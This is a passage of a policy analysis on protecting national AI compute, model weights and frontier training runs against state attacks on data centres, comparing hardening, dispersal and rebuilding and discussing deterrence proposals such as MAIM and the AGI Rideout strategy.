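Jesse Marks, an analyst whom Jones quotes, replies that AI sites are no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than the oil refineries and desalination plants that Gulf states have long defended. He thinks the important question is whether governments will give data centers the same protection. This is a fair point about the Gulf, where air defenses already exist. But an interceptor fired to save a data center can't also save a refinery, so governments have to decide how highly data centers rank. According to Forbes, only certain government agencies may jam or shoot down drones in the United States, so companies there can't defend their own data centers this way.

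A data centre's location can make it safer or more exposed. Two people told Reuters that the Stargate site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack during the war. The base's defences may help protect the site, but they also come with proximity to a target Iran already wants to hit.

On-site power protects against attacks on the grid. The National puts the price of a gigawatt of reliable supply in the UAE at $980 million for a gas-fired plant to serve data centers and $6.1 billion for solar panels with batteries, or about 3 percent and 20 percent of Stargate's price. The gas plant needs a pipeline, which an attacker could cut. The solar project needs no fuel, and bombing a few of its panels would achieve little, but its output still has to pass through substations and cables. An on-site plant also gives the owner another large target to defend.

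### Dispersal

Dispersing weights costs less than anything else in the first table. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that copying data to other regions is the cheapest way to protect it. Companies often store copies within one region because transfers within it cost less, but he recommends paying for the distant copy. For a two-terabyte file, the extra cost is trivial. The main drawback is the risk of theft, which encryption and a split key largely remove for copies in storage.

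Storing a checkpoint off-site is an inexpensive way to disperse the work a training run has already done. Dispersing the remaining training across distant sites is much harder, and Google DeepMind has tested its method for doing so only on models much smaller than today's largest. Spreading a run over several sites also gives intruders more places to tamper with it.

Dispersing national capacity reduces the loss from each hit. It also makes each site a less attractive target for expensive missiles, though not much less attractive for drones, since a $5,000 drone costs far less than even a $1 billion site. But every extra site needs its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling, according to The National, and defences around one campus can't cover ten sites in different parts of the country.

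Distance matters as much as the number of sites. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, attributes the first damage in Bahrain to debris from a nearby strike. If that is right, the site was damaged only because it was close to something else that was hit. Spreading the Abu Dhabi campus across the Emirates would help against a few drones, but every site would still be within Iran's range. Capacity on another continent would be safer from Iran, but useful only if the host country could be relied on to allow its use.

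### Rebuilding

Rebuilding lost weights is a last resort because it means paying for the whole training run again. An interrupted run with a good checkpoint needs only a replacement cluster to continue. The cheapest preparation is probably a contract in which the owner of a similar cluster agrees to hand it over after an attack. The two owners could make the promise mutual and test moving a run once a year. The arrangement fails if the same attack hits both clusters, or if the second owner's government needs that cluster for something more urgent.

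Rebuilding helps most when the goal is national capacity, though it does little in the first weeks. Axios reports that the Pentagon and other security agencies have little slack to replace lost capacity, particularly in wartime. A data center insurance broker told Forbes that policies typically exclude war, so the cost of rebuilding would fall on the owner or the government. Forbes also cites an estimate that refunding customers for March alone cost AWS $150 million, before any repairs.

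The greatest weakness of rebuilding is that attacks can continue. In July, four months after the first damage in Bahrain, satellite images showed new damage to two Amazon data centers there, according to The Washington Post's *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. Iran had claimed missile strikes on both. Any equipment Amazon had installed there since March would also have been at risk.

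### Three ways to spend the same budget

Suppose a country can afford 100 units of compute on two exposed sites and is considering three alternatives that cost the same. Plan A puts 50 units on one exposed site and 20 in a shelter that strikes can't destroy. Plan B puts 90 units on nine exposed sites. Plan C puts 80 units on two exposed sites and buys spares that restore 20 units within six months. Each strike destroys the largest remaining exposed site. A sustained campaign destroys all the exposed sites and everything the country rebuilds. The table shows how many units survive.

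| | Before | After one strike | After five strikes | Sustained campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two exposed sites | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| A: shelter | 70 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B: nine sites | 90 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| C: spares | 80 | 40, later 60 | 0, later 20 | 0 |

Suppose also that the country has saved its best model's weights and a recent checkpoint somewhere safe. Running the saved model takes a tiny fraction of one unit, but finishing the training run in time takes 40 units.

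| | After one strike | After five strikes | Sustained campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two exposed sites | Model runs, training finishes | Neither | Neither |
| A: shelter | Model runs | Model runs | Model runs |
| B: nine sites | Model runs, training finishes if four sites can work together | Same, but nothing is left for other users | Neither |
| C: spares | Model runs, training finishes, but other users wait six months | Model runs after six months | Neither |

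Plan A is the only one that keeps the model running through a campaign, but it does worse than the original two sites after a single strike. Half the budget goes to a shelter, so the country has one large exposed site, and losing it leaves 20 units instead of 50. After one strike, the spares in plan C provide no more total capacity over the first year than the original two sites would have, because the country has 40 units for six months and then 60, an average of 50.

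Plan B is likely to have the higher average capacity. It has 20 more units than plan A in peacetime, 60 more after one strike and 20 more after five. Plan A has 20 more in a sustained campaign, so its average could be higher only if a campaign were more likely than all the other outcomes combined. But an average counts every unit as equally valuable, and a country that falls from 5 units to none may lose the systems its hospitals and army use, while one that falls from 90 to 70 mostly loses convenience.

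A mixture works better than hardening, dispersal or rebuilding alone. In plan A, a sheltered unit costs 2.5 times as much as an exposed one. If essential users need 5 units, sheltering them takes an eighth of the budget, and the rest buys about 79 units on eight exposed sites. The country then has about 74 units after one strike, 35 after five and 5 in a campaign. It can no longer finish the training run after five strikes, but it can serve its essential users in all three cases.

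A government that cared only about the training run would choose differently. If it spent the whole budget on shelter, it would get 40 units, just enough to finish the run under any attack, but it would have 60 percent less compute in peacetime. The assumption that strikes can't stop a shelter is also least plausible for a site that large, because its cooling equipment is on the surface.

The price of shelter is the most uncertain number in the example. If Stargate's $30 billion includes its chips, and building underground doubled the cost of land, power and buildings, the whole site would cost about 1.4 times as much. At that price, plan A would have 36 sheltered units instead of 20, nearly enough for the run. If construction also took several extra years, the country would lack those units in the meantime.

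### A rule and its exceptions

The comparison suggests hardening weights, checkpoints, keys and a few emergency servers, because they are small, and dispersing inference, because it divides easily among sites. Most of the chip stock is too large to shelter, but new production can replace it.

Tightly coupled training doesn't fit the rule well. A frontier cluster is too large to shelter cheaply, its work doesn't divide easily, and a replacement may arrive too late for the run to matter. The developer can still apply the rule to parts of the run by protecting the checkpoint and arranging a second cluster in advance. If the methods for training across distant sites work at frontier scale, the developer could spread the run as it spreads inference, and the rule would mostly apply.

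Spreading inference across more sites raises the risk of theft, since each site that runs a model is another place to steal it from. An owner with a secret model could run it only at a few well-guarded sites and use an older or published model at the rest. After an attack, most users would then still have a model, though a slightly worse one.

Chip factories are large, and their owners can't replace them quickly enough to be useful. They are also hard to shelter, because the machines need very clean, stable buildings and large supplies of power and water. Of the three means, only dispersal helps much, and spreading production over several countries before a war takes years.

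The advice to replace what is large can also fail in a long campaign. If a rebuilt site works for *m* months before the next strike and each rebuild takes *r* months, the site is in use for *m*/(*m* + *r*) of the time. With three months of use and six months of rebuilding, that is one third, and each cycle uses up another set of spares. The result is worse if the attacker strikes again before the site reopens. Attacks hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain in March, around 1 April and in July, so a repair that needed six undisturbed months could not have been finished. In such a campaign, the owner should install the spares somewhere the attacker can't reach, or store them until the attacks stop. Under plan C, storing them would mean months with no compute, but the country would still have 20 units to install when the war ended.

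## Which goal states and developers should plan around

Copies of the weights and daily off-site checkpoints are cheap enough for every owner to keep, so the harder question is where the rest of the money should go. For a state, the most natural answer is national capacity. The argument for it has four premises:

1. After an attack, a state needs AI that runs.
2. Running it takes working chips, and an older model will do.
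3. Weights cost very little to keep.
4. A developer can repeat a lost training run if enough capacity remains.

If all four hold, capacity is the only goal that is both necessary and expensive. But each of the four has exceptions that affect what a state should buy.

### Testing the case for capacity

A country at war could do without much of its AI. Officials can read documents themselves, and hospitals treated patients before language models existed. A government might get more for its money by rehearsing how to work without AI than by protecting chips. Mazarr's RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, includes preparations for "operating in degraded modes" in its plan for a resilient society. But this works only while enough people still know how to do the job. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to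 critical infrastructure in the United States and that adoption is outpacing the safeguards. If a grid operator has replaced most of its forecasters with a model, it can't quickly rehire them. The government should ask each essential service how long it could manage without AI, and reserve compute for the ones that would fail within hours or days. These services will probably need much less compute than they normally use.

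An older model may not be good enough for cyber defence, and a newer one can also make up for missing chips. Epoch AI's growth figures imply that a unit of compute can do almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, so a country with a year-old model might need up to 1.8 times as many chips for the same job. The figure is probably lower, since an old model can use some of the improvements. Still, a country can download a recent open-weight model in an hour, and it has no comparable way to get chips.

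Storing weights is cheap, but the state usually doesn't own them. A ministry could have 100,000 working GPUs and no way to load the model its systems depend on, because the developer holds the only keys and can't be reached. The government could avoid this by requiring an encrypted copy at one of its own sites, with a split key that officials can reassemble without the company in an emergency. Developers may well object, since the copy gives thieves another target and officials a way to take the model. Governments have to settle this before a war, even though it is the smallest item in the budget.

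The last premise, that a developer can repeat a lost run, is false if the surviving sites are small and can't train a frontier model together. Even with a suitable cluster, repeating a run takes months. Whether a state can tolerate that delay depends on how close its rivals are and what they could do with the time.

The argument gives states good reason to protect the capacity to run models, but it doesn't show that they should want as much surviving capacity as possible.

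### A guaranteed minimum or the largest total

In the earlier budget example, a country that builds a 5-unit shelter has 5 or 6 fewer units of total compute in peacetime and after a few strikes. If a sustained campaign destroys every exposed site, the country still has 5 units instead of none.

Let *q* be the share of the coming years that the country expects to spend under such a campaign, and let one unit for essential users be worth *v* ordinary units. If essential users have first call on whatever survives, the shelter is worth its price when

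$$5vq > 6(1-q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad q > \frac{6}{5v+6}$$

| Value of an essential unit, in ordinary units | Time under a campaign that justifies the shelter |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 100 | 1.2% |

Even if essential units are worth ten ordinary ones, a shelter is justified only if the country expects more than one year of sustained attack in every nine. If they are worth 100, one year in 84 is enough. A shelter therefore makes sense for air defence or for keeping the grid stable, where failure could kill people, but makes little sense for a tax office. This is a reason to keep the guaranteed minimum small.

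In a limited strike, a rule that gives essential users priority on the remaining compute protects them as well as hardened data centers would. The United States would probably keep about 83 percent of its capacity after losing its five largest sites. That is far more than essential users need, provided the law and the software allow it to be reassigned to them.

The government should define the minimum as an amount of work, such as serving a set number of requests a day within two days of an attack, because a chip count soon stops being a useful measure. A shelter's capacity, like a stockpile's, becomes a smaller share of national capacity over time, so someone has to keep replacing its chips. This is easier to pay for if other customers can use the chips in peacetime.

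### When the training run should come first

Protecting the training run makes sense as the main goal if a short lead in AI could decide who dominates. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that a lead of a year or more could determine who wins a war.

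Hendrycks and Khoja explain how a much shorter lead could grow. They think the most plausible path to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. A country that started one only a few months before its rivals could move much faster from then on. They point out that most frontier AI companies plan to automate their research, and they think a state would be unwise to base its security on the hope that all of them are wrong.

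How much protection a lead needs depends on its length. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. In the earlier example, a cluster is lost on day 60 of a run and replaced by another half its size. The resulting delay is 44.5 days with an off-site checkpoint, which is a quarter of a six-month lead, and 164 days without one, which is nine tenths. Ordinary backups and a replacement cluster would therefore preserve most of a six-month lead, and a bunker would add fairly little.

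This calculation would change if AI began to speed up its own development. If automated research moved ten times as fast as research does today, a rival that kept going during a 44.5-day delay would make more than a year of progress at today's pace. Sheltering the run might then be worth its enormous cost, because a delay of even a few weeks would matter a great deal.

Mazarr doubts that such a moment will come. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields, with many discoveries needing years of testing and manufacturing before they have military value. Wildeford and Delaney add that a rival that falls behind could stay close by stealing the leader's weights. If a training run really would decide who dominates, a rival would also have every reason to attack it by all available means, including tampering and strikes on chip factories, which a bunker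 would not stop.

Checkpoints, tamper checks and an agreement for a second cluster are worth having regardless of who is right about recursive self-improvement. A sheltered frontier cluster is worth building only if a difference of weeks will be decisive, the shelter will survive an attack, and the rival won't stop the cluster from opening.

### Should states leave AI projects exposed?

Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, think leaving an AI project exposed to attack is safer for everyone, because a rival that knows it can stop the project later has less reason to attack now. They want states to agree not to fortify large data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if a state hardens its AI development anyway and refuses to negotiate, its rivals will have ample confirmation of hostile intent.

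Suppose, for example, that a rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it will one day have to stop the project. It would lose 1 unit from the war that a strike would bring and 10 units if the other side came to dominate it. A strike succeeds 80 percent of the time against an exposed cluster and 20 percent against a sheltered one. The table shows the rival's expected losses.

| State of the cluster | Strike now | Wait, and strike only if necessary |
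|---|---|---|
| Exposed, and will stay exposed | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Exposed now, but a shelter is under construction | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Already sheltered | 3.4 | 2.7 |

If the cluster stays exposed, the rival does better to wait than to attack. Once construction of a shelter begins, attacking becomes the better choice, because the rival will soon lose its chance. After the shelter opens, waiting is better again. The dangerous period is construction, which would probably take several years for a large underground site.

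With these probabilities, the rival prefers to strike during construction only if it considers domination more than about four times as bad as war. The example assumes that a successful strike ends the threat permanently. If strikes on compute delay a determined state by at most a few years, the rival gains much less from striking early.

#### Hardening as deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the threat of sabotage would work even against exposed sites, because the victim could rebuild its data centers and move its training elsewhere. Hardening the sites would make success even less likely, and an attacker who expects to fail may not attack, which strategists call deterrence by denial. This fits the last row of the table but does not solve the problem in the middle row.

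As an alternative to MAIM, they describe a policy in which the United States hardens its AI development, threatens massive retaliation and obscures its projects' progress from enemies. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. The secrecy seems the weakest part, since a rival that can't see a project may assume the worst.

In a comment beneath their essay, a defender of MAIM says that states should deliberately preserve their mutual vulnerability, even if technology makes AI projects easier to protect. For example, states might agree to keep their compute centralised. The commenter also says that stealing weights is arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between rivals. A state that accepted this would have to leave its best models open to theft, with no control over who stole them.

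Delaney later estimated how likely MAIM is to operate, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if America alone has superintelligence. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that China's attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The product is about 25 percent. These are one analyst's judgements, but they suggest that a state which left its projects exposed would be more vulnerable whatever happened, with perhaps a one-in-four chance of gaining stability.

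Delaney argues that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should want data centers in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. He thinks those who prefer the race should instead harden data centers in advance, invest in training across distant sites and make credible promises not to crush China. In both cases, he recommends research on verifying agreements and on making AI safe.

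Ordinary backups also matter a lot under his six-month threshold. In the examples of a 90-day run, a developer that loses its only cluster is never delayed by six months if it has an off-site checkpoint and finds a half-size replacement within two weeks. To cause that long a delay, a saboteur would have to attack repeatedly or hit the chip supply. Backups may therefore weaken MAIM more than bunkers would. Satellites can't see them, and developers seem very unlikely to agree to give them up.

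A government that accepted MAIM's logic could still choose, at least partly, which attacks its sites are exposed to. It could buy guards, fences and anti-drone systems, because these leave a site open to a great power's ballistic missiles.

#### Restraint with resilience

Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which relied on each side's ability to retaliate rather than on a constant threat to strike first. He also thinks the threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

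He proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress and back that promise with transparency. Each would watch the other's programmes closely and keep investing enough not to fall far behind. Each would also protect its AI infrastructure by dispersing, hiding and hardening parts of it, defending it actively and adding redundancy.

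Concealment fits badly with the rest of this plan because a state can't easily reassure a rival about a site it is hiding. Dispersal and redundancy don't have that problem. Construction remains dangerous in Mazarr's plan too, though a promise not to attack might reduce the danger if the rival believed it. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

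### The AGI Rideout strategy

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, however quickly it arrives, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The strategy is to make the AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Together, these should deter conflict, let American progress continue and leave leaders with as many options as possible.

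In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast released in September, Mueller and Frelinger explain the name. Leaders whose nuclear forces could ride out an attack had more time, because they didn't have to launch their missiles before the enemy's arrived. Mueller compares the AI competition to the shift from the 1950s, when both superpowers feared a disarming surprise attack, to the late 1960s, when their arsenals had become much harder to destroy and crises were less intense. Frelinger, who began at RAND as a nuclear analyst, says this shift made the system more forgiving of mistakes. They also compare AI development to shooting unmapped rapids, where the government has limited control and has to keep the boat upright.

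They therefore want the whole system that produces and uses AI to survive. Of the three goals, this is closest to national capacity measured over months and years. The country could lose a training run or a large site and still recover, and its leaders wouldn't have to choose between war and surrender that week.

An anonymous blog review, *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), lists the methods in Frelinger and Mueller's strategy as hardening, redundancy, dispersal and protection for personnel, along with a new agency to develop countermeasures and an intelligence center for AI. The review reports that they consider the strategy relatively cheap, but questions this because so much protection would be expensive and could slow innovation. The review is weak evidence of what they propose, but its objection about cost is reasonable. The cost depends almost entirely on whether resilience means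 backups, priority rules and spare transformers, or bunkers for large clusters.

The review also objects that Beijing could interpret American hardening as preparation for a breakout. The Cold War comparison only partly answers this. Both superpowers hid missiles in submarines and hardened silos, and each came to accept the other doing so. But those missiles mainly allowed their owners to retaliate, while a hardened AI project might let its owner escape retaliation if it led to a superintelligence that could defeat nuclear deterrence. One reason Delaney gives to doubt this is that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every warhead. If he is right, rivals have less reason to fear a hardened project, and Rideout has a better chance of calming them.

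Resilience deters only by making an attack less useful, because a surviving data center doesn't hurt the attacker. That may be why Frelinger and Mueller pair resilience with countermeasures against weapons.

### Protecting inference while leaving training exposed

A state might try to satisfy both sides by sheltering the chips that serve essential users and leaving its frontier training clusters unprotected. It could then keep serving those users after an attack, while its rivals could still interrupt a bid for dominance. This is difficult because the same chips can both serve users and train frontier models.

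Small, separate shelters solve part of the problem. Protecting 5 percent of American compute would take 35 bunkers of 20 megawatts, each with the equivalent of about 21,000 H100s. One bunker would need many years to complete a frontier training run. But all 35 together would have nearly half the computing power of Colossus 2, so they could become a serious training cluster if fast links connected them and the methods for training across distant sites worked at that scale.

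Inference may worry a rival more. The recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja fear would consist largely of inference, as AI systems read, reason and write code. At 16 chips per copy, the 35 bunkers could run about 47,000 copies of a trillion-weight model. The commenter who defended MAIM gave thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research as an example of a red line. Human and AI researchers would also need chips for experiments, which would leave less room for these copies, but a rival still could not reasonably treat the shelters as harmless.

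The state could make its intentions more believable by limiting the shelters to slow outside links and older chips, and by keeping its newest models out. Wildeford and Delaney mention an agreement to make AI infrastructure more specialised, and Hendrycks and Khoja suggest verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centers. Inspectors could check the cables between bunkers without seeing users' questions, but checking what the chips compute would be more intrusive.

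These limits are fairly easy to accept for a few thousand chips that serve the army, hospitals and the grid. The larger the sheltered share, the harder it is for a rival to tell it apart from a protected AI project. This is another reason to keep the minimum small, even if the government has plenty of money.

The exposed training clusters are also the country's largest reserve of inference capacity, if they survive.

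### What developers have reason to protect

Developers earn most of their money from inference. They own the weights and pay for an interrupted training run, but they can't shoot down missiles. They have strong incentives to provide some kinds of protection and almost none to provide others.

The cloud price of $3.50 an hour for a B200 gives a rough idea of what a lost run costs. At that price, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs costs $8.4 million a day. An attack on day 60 would destroy computing worth about $500 million if no off-site checkpoint survived, but only $8.4 million if the newest surviving copy was a day old. A competent developer therefore has enough reason to keep off-site copies without a government forcing it to.

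A standby cluster of the same size would cost about $3.1 billion a year. If the developer estimates a 1 percent chance each year of losing its main cluster, the standby would have to save it more than $300 billion per loss to pay for itself. An agreement with another developer to share compute if either loses its cluster would be far cheaper, but the two may be fierce competitors, which would give the one with the intact cluster a strong reason to delay.

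Developers that sell inference have a reason to spread their compute across sites, since a service that stays up keeps its customers. In a paper about accidents and other AI risks, RAND suggests that resilience could become an advantage for a firm or a nation. But a shortage after an attack would also raise prices, so a developer whose sites survived might earn more than before. It would sell to the highest bidders, which might not include hospitals.

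#### What companies disclose

Amazon warns investors in its annual reports that some of its systems are not fully redundant, that its recovery planning may not be sufficient and that its insurance may not cover the losses. It lists armed hostilities among the possible causes. These warnings are general and don't specify what share of Amazon's AI compute is at its largest site, how long a replacement would take or what would happen to a customer's training run.

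Cloud contracts are clearer about who bears the loss. AWS's standard customer agreement excludes liability for failures caused by war or terrorism, and makes customers responsible for backing up their own data. Under its service guarantees, AWS offers credits against future bills, except when the failure was caused by events outside its reasonable control. An online shop that pays $10,000 a month and loses $1 million in sales could therefore get at most $10,000 in credit, and possibly nothing. AWS's refunds to its Gulf customers seem to have gone beyond these terms. Large customers negotiate their own contracts, which are rarely public, so a ministry or an AI developer may have much better terms.

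The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all link stronger security against theft to more dangerous capabilities. None sets a recovery time for the loss of a data center, a maximum age for off-site checkpoints or an order in which customers would regain service. Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights doesn't cover these either. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against theft and tampering, but it has no rule about surviving the loss of a site.

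Companies may have detailed recovery plans that they reasonably keep secret because the plans could help an attacker. But a government that relies on these companies should see the plans in confidence and watch at least one test.

### Who pays for the difference

| Goal | What a developer would probably buy | What it would probably leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Several copies and protection against theft | A copy that the state can open without the company |
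| Training run | Off-site checkpoints, perhaps a deal for a second cluster | A standby or sheltered cluster |
| National capacity | Enough sites to keep paying customers | Shelters, shared spare transformers and priority for essential users |

There is little public-interest case for making anyone pay for a standby training cluster unless the government believes a training run will be decisive. The other omissions would cost less to fix, and they affect people who have no say in a developer's budget.

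#### Insurance

Insurers could reward safer designs by charging lower premiums for dispersed sites with tested backups, but ordinary policies exclude war. The US government backs terrorism insurance under a law that expires at the end of 2027 unless Congress renews it. The Treasury has to certify an attack as terrorism before the scheme pays, so owners could wait a long time to learn whether they are covered.

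That could be a problem after covert sabotage. Predd and colleagues ran seven games between June 2025 and April 2026 in which a Chinese influence campaign grew into physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign action quickly enough to respond. Insurers and owners would have the same difficulty, and billions of dollars would depend on the answer. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, which Western governments blamed on Russia, the drug company Merck spent years in court before New Jersey judges ruled that its insurers couldn't rely on a war exclusion.

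A government can insure property against enemy attack, as the United States did during the Second World War through the War Damage Corporation. A similar scheme for data centers could keep investors building and charge more for sites that ignored basic precautions. It would pay for rebuilding, but money can't produce chips or transformers in the first months after an attack, so insurance can't guarantee the minimum.

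#### Procurement

Procurement fits the guaranteed minimum better, because the government can specify what it wants. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, U.S. airlines promise aircraft to the military in an emergency in return for access to government business in peacetime. Cloud companies could promise compute on similar terms and rehearse the handover every year.

Putting 5 percent of American compute, which would need 0.7 gigawatts, in underground shelters would add between $0.5 billion and $2.4 billion to construction costs. This estimate is based on bunker prices that exclude power and cooling. The added cost is less than 0.4 percent of what the biggest American technology companies are spending on computing clusters this year. The chips and other equipment would cost far more, perhaps $20 billion at the price of the Stargate site in the Emirates. The government should therefore pay for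 the protection and let companies use the chips until an emergency.

Contracts could also secure the state's copy of the weights. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that defence and intelligence agencies agree on guidelines against weight theft and test them in a government facility. The same facility could hold encrypted copies of the models that essential services use.

#### Regulation

Rules work best for precautions that are cheap and easy to check. A regulator could require off-site copies, a yearly recovery test, confidential reports on large sites and shared substations, and a list of customers who get service first. The European Union already has similar rules for finance under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which since January 2025 has required banks and insurers to keep backups, test their recovery and plan how they would leave a critical technology supplier. Customers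 pay for this through slightly higher prices.

Regulation would be a poor way to get bunkers or air defence. A company that had to protect itself against ballistic missiles would probably build somewhere else, and a rival government might notice the rule before any bunker was finished. Governments normally handle defence against other states, and taxpayers should bear most of the cost. It would also be fair to charge the owners of the largest sites, because an owner that puts a gigawatt of compute in one place creates a target that others have to defend.

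### How the answer changes with the attacker, the war and the country

An enemy that wants to interrupt services, as Iran did, threatens capacity first. The defender should spread inference over distant regions and make sure users can move between them. An enemy that wants to prevent a particular model will target the training cluster, its backups and its staff, and may prefer tampering to missiles. Against that enemy, old checkpoints and independent checks are more useful than extra inference sites. Criminals and small groups of saboteurs can rarely do more than stop one site, so ordinary backups and guards should be enough. State and local officials may still have to respond before anyone knows who attacked.

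In a war of a few days, a large country can mostly rely on what survives, and rebuilding hardly matters. Over several months, repairs and new chips determine how quickly ordinary users get their service back. In a sustained campaign, the sheltered minimum may be all that is left at home. After a year or more, chip factories become more important than any data center.

Only a few countries need to think about frontier training. The United States and China should prioritize copies of the weights, then a small guaranteed minimum of compute, cheap protection for runs, and the ability to rebuild. A shelter for a frontier cluster comes last and carries the greatest risk of provoking a rival. A mid-sized country with two or three large sites could lose most of its capacity in one night. It can't gain much safety by spreading compute across domestic sites, so it needs a larger share in shelters or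 abroad.

A country that rents nearly all its compute abroad has a different problem. Its capacity depends on contracts with foreign providers, so it could lose service even while it is at peace. Brookings expects data centers to attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals, and an attack on the host country could also cut off its foreign customers. The host might also use emergency powers to give its own army and hospitals first claim on the chips. A cut undersea cable would also interrupt service for a while.

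Such a country should rent computing capacity in at least two host countries that are unlikely to be in the same war, and ask both the governments and the companies to promise access in an emergency. It should also keep the weights of a good open-weight model at home, with enough servers to run it. At $28 an hour each, a hundred eight-GPU servers would cost about $25 million a year. They could answer 1.6 million analysts' questions a day if each server can answer 16,000. They would draw less than two megawatts, including some cooling, and would fit in a few well-protected rooms in different cities. Rivals are unlikely to mistake them for an attempt to build superintelligence.
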